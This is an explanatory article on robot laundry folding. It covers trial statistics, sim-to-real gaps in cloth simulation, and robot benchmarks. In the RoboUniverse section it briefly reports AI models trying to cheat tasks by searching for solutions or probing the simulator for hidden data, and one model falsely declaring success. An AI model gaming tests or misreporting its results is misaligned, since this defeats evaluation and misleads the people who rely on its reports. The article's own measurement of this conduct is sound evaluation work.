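Each of χ0's results comes from ten trials with each of three types of garment. If the trials are independent, a robot with a 74 percent success rate will succeed in all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten successes in ten trials are therefore compatible, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74 percent.

For n successes without a failure, the lowest compatible rate is 0.05^(1/n).

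| Successes in a row | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74 percent |
| 30 | 90 percent |
| 100 | 97 percent |
| 299 | 99 percent |

In a small test, a single failure greatly changes the measured success rate. Nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 61 percent. Amin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts. If a robot succeeded in 270 of them, its true rate would be at least about 87 percent at the same level of confidence.

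Uncertainty about a robot's success rate also makes its speed uncertain. A robot that succeeds in all ten trials could have a true success rate of 100 percent or 74 percent. If it takes 40 seconds for a successful fold and spends 180 seconds on each failed attempt, it needs 40 seconds per folded garment at the higher rate and an average of 103 seconds at the lower.

Small tests are even worse at ranking methods. A policy that succeeds in all ten trials may be no better than one that succeeds in seven. If two equally good policies each had ten trials and failed three times between them, all three failures would fall to the second policy about one time in ten. The risk of a misleading ranking grows when researchers compare many variants and pick the best.

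A similar problem affects Xiaomi's lead of about 12 towels in an hour. Two equally fast policies will differ by chance, because some towels take longer to fold than others. The standard deviation of that difference is about 6 towels if the standard deviation of folding times is half their average, and about 11 if it equals the average. The result suggests that Xiaomi's method helped, but a few more hours of folding would have provided much stronger evidence.

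All these calculations assume that the robot's working conditions stay the same. A thousand trials with the same table, lighting and clothes would measure the success rate under those conditions very precisely, but they wouldn't show how the robot performs in another room.

### New places and outside tests

Amin and colleagues took their robot to an unfamiliar home, where it folded new items of laundry for over two hours without interruption. This is encouraging evidence of reliability, but they measured throughput in their main laundry tests and not in this home, so it is unclear how much of the speed gained through practice the robot kept there.

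Physical Intelligence has since tried to combine the skills of its specialised policies in one general model, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes as "steerable". According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model's training data includes notes on the quality and speed of each demonstration. The model can therefore learn from slow or failed attempts without treating them as good examples, which extends the idea behind RECAP's positive and negative labels.

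Physical Intelligence says that its π0.7 model performs as well as its earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. *π0.7* (2026) adds that the model enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any folding data from that robot. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be an important advance in generality, because a company could change its robots without recording all the demonstrations again. But matching the specialist models is not evidence of faster folding.

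Instructions can also greatly affect how well such a model performs. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that a startup's model succeeded with an air fryer 5 percent of the time without guidance and 95 percent of the time when people guided it through the task. Exame also notes that the startup compared the model with its own earlier models, and that its claims are hard to check because widely accepted benchmarks are lacking.

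Other work from the same company supports the idea that practice helps. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a reinforcement learning method that raises throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data. On Physical Intelligence's website, a laundry business that uses the company's models reports that garments now take less time to fold, though the business's remote staff still intervene. Neither result is an independent test of RECAP.

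Yu and colleagues built their own version of RECAP's progress estimate and compared it with one they had developed themselves. Their estimate was steadier and led to better folding. But they were testing their own method against a rival, and they put RECAP's estimate into π0.5 instead of the model Physical Intelligence had used. Their results cast some doubt on whether RECAP measures progress in the best way. They didn't test the main finding, that rounds of practice on a robot make it faster.

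Outside researchers may soon be able to test that finding. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, published on 13 October 2026, announced a trial service that lets developers upload data, adapt the company's latest models and run them on their own robots. The models stay on remote servers, so network delays could affect the timing. Even so, another laboratory could let a robot practise in one room, then time it folding the same basket of clothes there and in an unfamiliar room. The published trials show that practice can make a robot faster where it has practised, and this experiment would measure how much of that speed it keeps elsewhere.

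## Training in simulation and what is lost on the real robot

Physical Intelligence's folding robots got faster with practice, but the practice took many hours of robot time, and a person had to judge every fold. Training in a simulator, which calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, requires neither. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a task at once, reset each one instantly, and score every attempt automatically, because it stores the position of everything in the scene.

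Simulated robots don't break. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI gave a robot hand about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Parts of the real hand wore out so often that the team had to redesign some of them. A wider pulley in the wrist, for example, made its tendons last three times as long.

A policy trained in simulation learns the simulator's physics, including its errors. If the simulated friction is too high, the policy may learn to lift a towel by a narrow edge that would slip out of a real gripper. If the simulated motors respond too quickly, the real arm will overshoot. The simulator also has to get shapes, masses, contact forces and sensor errors about right. Reinforcement learning makes mistakes in any of these more harmful, because it favours the movements that earn the most reward, even if they work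 only because of a flaw in the simulator. The resulting loss of performance on the real robot is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

### Domain randomization and the OpenAI hand

*Domain randomization* changes the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next. The policy has to cope with a wide range of simulated worlds, and engineers hope that the real one lies within that range. OpenAI used this method in 2018 to teach a five-fingered hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. Its engineers chose the ranges themselves and spent months adjusting them. For the Rubik's Cube in 2019, they automated the choice:

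1. Start with one simulated hand whose settings match measurements of the real one.
2. Set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range. Draw the others at random from their ranges and let the policy try the task.
3. After enough attempts, widen the range if the policy succeeds often, and narrow it if the policy succeeds rarely.
4. Repeat with other properties, while training the policy on simulated hands drawn from the current ranges.

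The properties included size, mass, friction, gravity, motor delay, slack in the joints and sensor noise. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the hand it was controlling. In simulation, it needed about 5.6 seconds to turn the cube over for the first time, but only about 4 seconds after some practice within the same attempt.

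A separate network estimated the cube's position from camera images, and the engineers trained it with varied lighting, colours, materials and camera angles. Without these variations, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, about what random guessing would give. With them, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

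Akkaya and colleagues first tested their method on the block. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 orientations in a row in simulation, out of a possible 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy with automatic ranges averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32 on the real hand. When they reran the original 2018 policy on the real hand, its average fell from 18.8 to 4, presumably because they had since modified the hand.

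They then tested each policy ten times on the cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. A full solution took 43 moves, counting both face turns and rotations of the whole cube.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average successful moves | Half solution | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
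| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| Same policy as above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20 percent | 0 percent |

A 20 percent chance of completing 43 moves corresponds to a success rate of about 96 percent per move, so the hand was fairly reliable at each step. But learning one task with one object took several months of training on 64 graphics cards and 920 computers.

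### Why running transfers better than folding

Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, cutting more than a quarter from the previous year's best Robot Games time of over 12 seconds (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). Folding has improved far less steadily, partly because running is much easier to simulate.

X-Humanoid's engineers designed Tiangong Ultra, which is most of what a simulation of the race has to contain. They know the length and mass of every part and the strength of every motor, and the track is flat and hard. Sensors inside a robot measure its joint angles and tilt directly. For a humanoid with 30 joints, about 72 numbers describe the position and speed of the whole body.

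The sprinting robot's feet also make few and brief contacts with the ground. БНТ Новини's *Рекордният спринт на китайския робот показва предимствата и ограниченията на хуманоидите*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report, says the robot took more than 50 strides over the 100 metres, compared with Bolt's 41. Short strides help it keep its balance and give it a chance to correct an error about every sixth of a second.

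A backflip involves even less contact. Once the robot has left the ground, its centre of mass nearly follows a parabola and its angular momentum stays almost constant. A simulator with the right masses can therefore predict the flight accurately, and the difficult parts are the push-off and the landing.

Even for running, simulation doesn't replace testing on the real robot. The Straits Times' *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China’s robot champion races towards real-world work* describes days of round-the-clock testing, with engineers repairing battered robots between races. One robot, Tiangong Ultra, failed to stop in time after the final and hit a barrier. Jack Guo, who leads its development, expects developing AI for complex autonomous tasks to take longer than making the body stable and reliable.

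Engineers know a folding robot's arms as well as they know a running robot's legs, but they know little about the towel. Its stiffness and friction depend on the fabric and on how worn or damp it is. The cloth touches itself in many places, and hidden layers drag on one another. Folding mistakes also tend to last. A sleeve that lands under the shirt stays there until the robot pulls it out, whereas a running robot can correct a bad step with its next one.

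Training in simulation can work for hands, not only legs. OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a real cube after training only in simulation, because its engineers could model the cube's 26 pieces and vary the properties they were unsure of. This would be harder to do for a heap of laundry.

### How simulators represent cloth

Most simulators use one of three kinds of cloth model:

- In a *mass-spring* model, the program calculates the forces on a grid of masses joined by springs and moves the masses at each time step. Stiff springs require very short time steps, or the simulated cloth starts to shake and fly apart.
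- A *particle* model, usually position-based dynamics, first moves the points freely. It then shifts them until neighbouring points are about the right distance apart. This is fast and stable, but the cloth may stretch too much or pass through itself.
- A *finite-element* model divides the cloth into small triangles and calculates how much each one resists stretching, shearing and bending. Engineers can measure these properties on a piece of real fabric. The calculation is usually more accurate, but it takes longer.

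Gripping is a problem for all three. Many simulators avoid it by attaching the cloth to the gripper whenever the fingers close near it. In *FabricBench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a finite-element simulator in which only contact forces hold the cloth, and compared it with existing ones. They replayed the same movements 45 times in each simulator, with two grippers picking up a T-shirt, holding it and letting go. A real robot completed all three steps with these movements.

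In Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, the simulated robot picked up the shirt in only 3 of the 45 trials and never held on to it. With two cloth programs in Newton, an open-source simulator, the robot held the shirt in 39 and 45 trials but never released it, because the simulated fingers had sunk into the fabric. In the new simulator, the robot completed all 45 trials.

Simplified friction can also keep cloth from coming off the gripper. In many simulators, gripped cloth creeps even when the grip should hold. Engineers can reduce the creep by setting the friction too high, but then any cloth wrapped around a fingertip stays stuck. Wrapping multiplies the pull that friction can resist by e^(μθ), where μ is the friction coefficient and θ is the wrap angle in radians. For half a turn, the factor is about 5 if μ is 0.5 and about 111 if μ is 1.5.

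Simulating cloth realistically also takes a lot of computing. On one NVIDIA H20 graphics card, the new simulator needs 6.8 milliseconds to calculate 2 milliseconds of T-shirt flattening, so it runs at less than a third of real speed. If each card simulated one shirt at a time, 13,000 years of practice would take about 44,000 cards a full year. Simulating several shirts at once on each card might reduce that number considerably, but simulated practice clearly takes much more computing for cloth than for rigid objects.

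### Simulated cloth compared with real cloth

*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany et al., 2023) measured the gap between simulated and real cloth for a towel, a linen cloth and a chequered cloth, each 50 by 70 centimetres. Two robot arms held each cloth by two corners. In one test they flung it, and in the other they slowly lowered it onto a table and dragged it. A depth camera recorded the cloth's shape, and the researchers replayed the same movements in four simulators.

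They first tuned each simulator's settings to match the recordings. They then measured the average distance from each point of the simulated cloth to the nearest recorded point. The table gives their results for the towel, assuming the published figures are in metres, which fits the size of the cloth.

| Simulator | Cloth model | Average error before landing, fling | Average error, slow lowering and dragging |
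|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Mass-spring | 7.9 cm | 7.9 cm |
| SOFA | Finite-element | 7.8 cm | 8.9 cm |
| Bullet | Finite-element | 15.5 cm | 9.7 cm |
| Flex | Particle | 16.8 cm | 8.0 cm |

These distances add up the errors along three axes, so the straight-line errors are somewhat smaller. But when the robots flung the real towel and the real linen cloth in the same way, the two differed by only 3.6 to 5 centimetres on this measure. The simulated towel therefore matched the real towel less closely than the linen did. This comparison may slightly overstate the simulators' errors, because the simulated cloth included parts that were hidden from the camera on the real cloth.

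Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, avoided that problem by measuring from the recorded points to the simulated garment. Wenkang Hu led this work as well as *FabricBench*. The team used laboratory instruments to measure each fabric's thickness, weight and resistance to stretching and bending, and entered the results in their own simulator. Averaged over seven garments, and again assuming metres, the errors were:

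| Simulator | Fling | Fold | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGBench's own | 4.1 cm | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Isaac Sim | 6.1 cm | 3.3 cm | 4.0 cm |
| PyBullet | 6.4 cm | 2.7 cm | 3.9 cm |

The team was testing its own simulator, and for this comparison it moved the simulated cloth directly, without a gripper. But all three programs had errors about twice as large for flinging as for folding. Timing may explain part of the difference, since cloth moving at one metre per second travels 3 centimetres in 30 milliseconds.

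Simulators are least accurate for fast movements, which is a particular problem when training a faster robot, because a policy rewarded for speed will tend towards those movements. SpeedFolding, for example, seems to have spread the cloth mostly by flinging it.

### What happens with real garments

For *FabricBench*, Hu and colleagues generated 200 simulated demonstrations of each of six tasks and trained π0.5 on them, without any real data for those tasks. They then ran the policies on a real two-armed robot.

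| Task | Success in simulation (50 trials) | Success on the real robot (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a silk cloth | 98 percent | 70 percent |
| Flatten a silk cloth | 86 percent | 65 percent |
| Flatten a T-shirt | 82 percent | 55 percent |
| Carry a bag | 66 percent | 50 percent |
| Pack a snack into a bag and lift it | 92 percent | 85 percent |
| Fold a T-shirt | 36 percent | 35 percent |

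The average fell from 77 to 60 percent. This is still impressive, because π0.5 never succeeded on the real robot without the simulated demonstrations. A gap between simulation and the real robot may remain for T-shirt folding despite the close match, because seven successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 18 to 57 percent.

The largest drops were in lifting silk, which depends on friction, and in the two flattening tasks, which involve flings. This pattern is uncertain with only 20 real trials per task, but it fits the simulator's behaviour. In simulation, halving or doubling the fabric's stiffness and weight had little effect on picking up and folding, while flinging was sensitive mainly to air resistance. Better measurements of stiffness might therefore help less than better models of friction and air resistance.

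Crumpled clothes were difficult even in the simulation. π0.5 flattened the T-shirt in 82 percent of trials when one sleeve corner was folded in, as in its demonstrations. The success rate fell to 44 percent when half the shirt was folded in, and to 12 percent after random deep folds at the corners. Changing only the colours and patterns lowered it from 82 to 76 percent. Engineers can easily vary the colour of a simulated shirt, but they also need to generate the kinds of crumples found in a real laundry basket.

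*GarmentPile++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for separating a single garment from a pile. The robot lifts a garment, and an image-and-language model checks whether a second one has come with it. If so, the robot starts again. In simulation, the success rate was 90 percent on open surfaces and 87 percent in baskets and boxes, compared with 82 and 79 percent for an earlier method. However, according to *FabricBench*, the simulator they built on adds artificial stickiness between fingers and fabric. Some grips that held in simulation might slip on a real robot.

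### Narrowing the gap with real data

Engineers can tune a simulator to real measurements before training. OpenAI added missing tendons and pulleys to its simulated hand and adjusted the joints to match recordings of the real one, which improved performance significantly. Tuning is harder for cloth. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues ran two search methods for up to 500 rounds each and still had the errors shown in the table. They also concluded that the settings must be retuned whenever the simulator's time step changes. A laundry could perhaps measure its standard towels, but a household robot will keep encountering new fabrics, so it would still need domain randomization around the measured values.

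Another option is to train one policy on both real and simulated examples. Simulated examples add variety, while real ones show how cloth slips and what the cameras record. The proportions matter because the simulator's errors could dominate if it supplies nearly all the data. With 10,000 simulated demonstrations and 100 real ones, drawing half of every training batch from each group would use each real demonstration 100 times as often as each simulated one. More simulated data doesn't guarantee a better policy, as GR00T N1.7's low score in the *HWAM* tests suggests.

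A *learned world model* replaces the handwritten physics with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the cameras will show after a given movement. The policy can then practise on these predictions. Nobody has to measure the towel's stiffness, because its effects are visible in the recordings. Gobano uses such a model.

A world model's predictions are reliable only for situations similar to the recorded ones, and each prediction is the starting point for the next, so errors carry forward. If the model had a 95 percent chance of keeping the layers of a towel right during each second, its chance of keeping them right for 20 seconds would be 36 percent (0.95²⁰). A policy that practises on these predictions may also learn movements that succeed only because the model is wrong, as it can with an ordinary simulator.

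*FabricBench* includes two policies of a related kind, which learn to predict future images along with the robot's movements. Over the six simulated tasks, LingBot-VA averaged 70 percent and Fast-WAM 50 percent, against 77 percent for π0.5. When the silk cloth had an unfamiliar colour or pattern, Fast-WAM's success rate at flattening it fell from 64 percent to zero, while LingBot-VA's stayed at 86 percent. Evidently, learning to predict images doesn't guarantee that a policy can handle a new towel. These tests did not involve practice on predicted images, so they provide little evidence of how well such practice works.

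### What a simulated time means

Simulation is good for comparing methods. Every policy can start from exactly the same crumpled shirts, and researchers can run enough trials to avoid the uncertainty of ten attempts on a real robot. Simulated benchmarks such as RoboUniverse rely on these advantages. But a ranking in simulation may not hold in reality. Hu and colleagues found that tasks that were harder in simulation were usually harder on the real robot too, but π0.5 was the only policy they tested on the real robot, so their results don't show whether the simulator ranks different policies correctly.

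Simulated times are harder to interpret than simulated success rates. A simulator can stop its clock while the policy computes, so the simulated time excludes these pauses unless someone adds them. In Chen's tests, pauses took up 27 to 55 percent of the steps. At those rates, a fold that takes 40 seconds without pauses would take 55 to 89 seconds.

Failures add more time. A robot that flattened T-shirts at the success rates in *FabricBench*, retrying until it succeeded, would need an average of 1.2 attempts per shirt in simulation and 1.8 in reality. If every attempt, simulated or real, took the same time, the real robot would take about 50 percent longer per shirt. Simulated times are therefore usually better read as lower limits than as forecasts.

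## What robot benchmarks measure and what they leave out

AI models' scores on general benchmarks rose quickly in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

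Scores on simulated robot benchmarks can rise quickly. GPT-6 Astra completed 54.6 percent of the 500 tasks in RoboUniverse-Verified, a benchmark from November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out within three months of it, completed 85.8 percent. But neither model did well with cloth, and the scores don't show how long either would take on a real robot.

### How RoboUniverse-Verified works

*RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on videos of real robots. For each video, an AI model rebuilt the scene in the simulator Isaac Sim. It also wrote an instruction, a control program to complete the task, and a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an attempt has succeeded. Ten human experts then reviewed the 500 test tasks. They kept a task only if its control program completed it reliably, so every task is possible in the simulator. The robot has one arm in 200 of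 the tasks and two in the other 300.

The models in the test work as *coding agents*, which control the robot by writing and running programs. An agent gets an instruction of about 40 words, camera images, and the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. Its programs send target positions for the joints and receive new images. Nobody tells the agent which joint angles will bring the gripper to a given point, so it also has to work out the arm's geometry.

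The agent has one attempt, can't reset the scene, and must decide for itself when it has finished. The verifier checks the outcome only after that, using the simulation's exact state, which the agent never sees. It typically checks about six conditions, such as whether a lid is open and whether the gripper has let go, and all of them must hold.

Hiding the verifier makes the test harder and more realistic. Many older benchmarks end an attempt as soon as the simulator detects success, so a robot can keep trying until something works and never has to recognise that it has succeeded. Real robots have to judge success themselves, and models often do this badly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, wrongly declared success in about eight of a sample of 21 failed attempts. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another test of coding agents, records when each agent claims to have finished so that researchers can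 compare the claim with a hidden verifier's result.

Secrecy also prevents cheating. The seven weakest models in Liu and colleagues' comparison tried to get around the task in 11.4 percent of their attempts, for example by searching the web for solutions or probing the simulator for hidden data, but none obtained either. The four strongest models tried this in only 0.1 percent of attempts.

### Rigid objects and cloth

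The four strongest models scored between 49 and 86 percent overall, while none of the other seven exceeded 10 percent. The table shows the results of the top four on all tasks and on four of the benchmark's eight categories.

| Model | All tasks | Pick and place, one arm | Carrying and handing over, two arms | "Deformable", one arm | "Deformable", two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 85.8 percent | 86.7 percent | 96.8 percent | 79.4 percent | 75.6 percent |
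| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.8 percent | 80.0 percent | 87.1 percent | 66.2 percent | 75.6 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.6 percent | 66.7 percent | 65.6 percent | 42.6 percent | 55.1 percent |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.4 percent | 53.3 percent | 61.3 percent | 32.4 percent | 39.7 percent |

Most of the tasks in the last two columns don't involve folding, so the best models' fairly good scores there are weak evidence that they can handle laundry. Of the 68 tasks in the one-armed "deformable" category, 20 involve wiping, 14 stirring, 7 pouring, and only 7 folding or spreading something. In the two-armed category, 33 of the 78 tasks involve pouring and similar transfers.

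Liu and colleagues therefore also sorted the tasks by the movement they require. The top four models averaged 77 percent at handing an object from one arm to the other, 74 percent at screwing and twisting, and 68 percent at picking and placing. On cloth they averaged 36 percent, with individual scores from 28 to 41 percent.

Models that scored higher overall did only slightly better on cloth tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 52 percent over all tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 81 percent. The second pair scored 35 to 38 points higher than the first on pick-and-place, assembly and tool tasks, but only 3 points higher on cloth.

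The 3-point gain on cloth tasks is uncertain because the benchmark has relatively few of them. If it has 40, each pair of models made 80 attempts, and chance could shift the difference between the pairs by about 15 points either way. The true gain could then be as high as 18 points, still only about half the gain on rigid objects.

All four models failed a task in which the robot had to fold a towel in half. GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally, Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol left the layers misaligned. Each model had only one attempt, and four failures in four attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 53 percent. The scores across all the cloth tasks are better evidence of a general weakness.

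### Failures after contact

About 80 percent of the top four models' failures came after the robot had made contact with the object. The weaker models failed earlier. They completed 32 percent of the tasks that only required pressing something or knocking it over, but at most 4 percent in any category that required a grip. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models mostly interpreted the tasks correctly but couldn't control the arm well enough to complete them.

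The strongest models could usually grip an object but often didn't finish the task precisely. In a task that involved putting a lid on a container, GPT-6.2 Astra left the lid 6 millimetres off centre and tilted by 5.6 degrees. The verifier's limits were 2 millimetres and 4 degrees. In the camera image, the failed placement looked almost identical to Claude Opus 5.5's successful one.

Another task required pressing a button that could move 3.5 millimetres. GPT-6.2 Astra never reached the button. The other three models pushed it beyond its limit with forces of 70 to 138 newtons, roughly the weight of 7 to 14 kilograms. A person would feel the button stop, but the models received no force readings.

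Physical Intelligence's robots also lack force sensors, but their wrist cameras show the rubber fingertips deforming. A simulator that shows rigid fingers removes this visual clue to force. The button results may therefore depend as much on the simulated sensors as on the models' skill.

### The paused clock

Time in RoboUniverse passes only while the robot moves, not while the agent examines an image, writes a program or thinks about what to do next. A model that thinks for a second between movements can therefore get the same score as one that thinks for ten minutes. RoboUniverse also limits real time, but the score doesn't depend on how much of it an agent uses.

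The limit on movement is also generous. The median task allows 3,000 control steps. Liu and colleagues give examples of a one-armed robot that takes 20 steps a second and a two-armed robot that takes 15, so 3,000 steps last 2.5 minutes for the first and 3 minutes 20 seconds for the second. By comparison, Xiaomi's real robot needed about 50 seconds per towel.

Coding agents often work in many short rounds, looking at the scene after each small movement. In one successful run, a model that Liu and colleagues trained took 22 rounds to close a drawer. In another benchmark, it took 76 rounds to move an apple from a counter to a sink. If each round required ten seconds of computing, the robot would have stood still for almost 4 minutes in the first case and almost 13 in the second, and none of that would have counted as simulated time.

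Pausing the clock can also raise the success rate. If a towel starts to slip from the gripper, it stays in midair until the agent has decided how to respond. An agent could fling a towel a few hundredths of a second at a time and inspect the cloth after each movement. With a real robot, the towel would land on the table before the agent had finished processing the first image.

RoboUniverse measures whether a model can eventually find the right movements, which is a reasonable way to compare models. But its scores don't reflect speed, so even an agent that scores 100 percent might be too slow to do laundry.

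### How LIBERO filled up

Most robot policies are not coding agents, and researchers have usually tested them on simulated suites such as LIBERO, which dates from 2023. LIBERO has 130 tasks, and researchers use 40 of them for testing. Unlike RoboUniverse, it doesn't reserve separate tasks for the test, so researchers score a policy on the same tasks it learned from demonstrations.

Under these conditions, policies have come close to a perfect score. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a VLA, succeeded in 96.75 percent of its attempts at the standard tasks, and in 92 percent even on the suite's long tasks.

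*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a harder version of the same tasks, with 10,030 variants that change the camera position, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of the objects. According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), the official rules require developers to train a policy only on the standard LIBERO data and then test it without further adaptation.

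ABot-M0's success rate fell to 80 percent on LIBERO-Plus, which means its failure rate rose sixfold, from about 3 percent to 20 percent. When only the robot's starting position changed, the model failed in 39 percent of attempts. The table compares ABot-M0 with three other models.

| Model | All variants | Camera moved | Starting position changed | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
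| OpenVLA | 15.6 percent | 0.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 23.0 percent | 8.1 percent |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 percent | 56.4 percent | 31.9 percent | 79.5 percent | 88.7 percent |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0 percent | 65.7 percent | 60.8 percent | 83.9 percent | 94.9 percent |
| ΔWAM | 87.8 percent | 60.9 percent | 96.2 percent | 91.2 percent | 86.8 percent |

Moving the camera probably hurts performance so much because a policy trained with a fixed camera can learn to match each place in the picture to a movement, without working out where a bowl is in the room. After the camera moves, the same place in the picture corresponds to a different place on the table. Similarly, a policy that has always started from one position may have learned little more than a path to repeat.

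Newer models do better overall, but not on every kind of change. The last three models in the table score 70 to 88 percent overall, but 56 to 66 percent when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026), which describes the model with the highest overall score, reports that the best competitor scored about 15 points higher on the camera test. It also reports a success rate of only 58.4 percent when the objects were rearranged.

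A total score can hide such weaknesses. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of fourteen with a total of about 70 percent, but it succeeded in only 9.8 percent of attempts when the camera moved. Totals also depend on how many variants of each kind of change a benchmark contains. ΔWAM's total is 87.8 percent, but its unweighted average across the seven kinds of change would be at most 84 percent, even with a perfect score for sensor noise, so the total must partly reflect the mix of variants.

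These results matter for folding because someone in a laundry will eventually bump the camera, and tables differ from home to home. LIBERO-Plus tests such changes one kind at a time, but a robot in a new home would encounter several at once, along with cloth that doesn't behave like the simulator's.

### Comparisons on real robots

Tests on real robots avoid errors in simulated physics, but it is hard to give two policies the same conditions. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions addressed this by running two policies one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which was which. The evaluators chose their own tasks. More than 600 of these comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site.

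*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach and standardises its tests. It combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones on three types of two-armed robot. Before each real trial, an operator lays a stored picture over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score the recording without knowing which policy produced it. But each policy gets only ten trials per task, so its true success rate remains very uncertain.

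In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) set out to evaluate policies on real robots at large scale. The BEHAVIOR challenge is run in simulation instead. Its benchmark defines 1,000 everyday activities, but according to Liu and colleagues, its experiments and challenges have evaluated only 3 to 100 of them.

The largest recent comparison on real robots is *RoboColosseum*, by Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026). Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators compared five VLAs and three general AI models in 5,699 pairs of trials at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The general models used camera images to choose one movement at a time, rather than writing programs.

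In each of six categories, including deformable objects, no system completed more than 13 percent of the tasks. The success rate across all systems was 30.7 percent on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent on tasks rated 9 or 10.

The main ranking estimates each policy's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the formula

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

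A policy whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of completing it. If the task is two units harder, the chance is 12 percent. This lets researchers compare policies that attempted different tasks, but a high rating means only that a policy is better than its rivals. For example, the VLA MolmoAct2 has an expected score of 58 to 77 percent against an average system. In these comparisons, the system that gets further wins, and a tie counts as half a win. MolmoAct2 completed only 6 to 13 percent of the tasks.

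The general models did surprisingly well against VLAs trained for these robots. They got further in the task in 394 of 901 direct comparisons, while the VLAs got further in 265 and the rest were ties. Both had the same limit on control steps, but a general model also had to contact a remote server before every movement, up to 30 times per trial. At ten seconds per call, that would add five minutes. The comparison therefore doesn't show which system would finish a day's work first.

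Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76.8 percent of the simulated RoboUniverse tasks but at most 13 percent in any category on real robots. The difference can't all be attributed to the simulator, because the tasks were different and, on the real robots, the model used a lower reasoning setting, couldn't write programs, and had at most 800 control steps, compared with a median of 3,000 in simulation. Still, the simulated score is a poor predictor of how well the model would do everyday tasks with a real robot in an office.

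### Two tests with towels

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the five VLAs learn a new task from 100 demonstrations. Two of the 20 tasks involved a towel. In one, a single arm had to put a towel into a basket within 20 seconds. In the other, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to walk up to a towel lying flat on a table and fold it within 150 seconds. Each policy had 25 trials at each task.

| Policy | Towel in basket, success rate | Towel folded, success rate | Towel folded, average progress |
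|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 2.4 percent |
| π0.5 | 96 percent | 0 percent | 24.8 percent |
| G0.5 | 80 percent | 0 percent | 3.2 percent |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56 percent | 0 percent | 16.8 percent |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36 percent | 0 percent | 22.4 percent |

The basket task hardly depends on the shape of the cloth, since the robot can grip the towel anywhere. If a benchmark tested only tasks like this, a robot could earn a perfect score with towels without ever having folded one.

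The progress score for folding gives equal credit for each of five steps, the first of which is walking forward. π0.5 scored 24.8 percent, or about one and a quarter steps on average, so much of its progress may have been walking. The five policies failed all 125 of their combined folding trials, which is compatible with an average success rate as high as about 2.4 percent.

A policy's rank also depended heavily on the test. With the same type of arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker into a pen holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 22 trials. Among the five VLAs on this arm, π0.5 ranked last in the open comparison and first after training on the 100 demonstrations. A laundry choosing a model would learn more from a small test with towels than from either ranking.

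### When benchmarks understate ability

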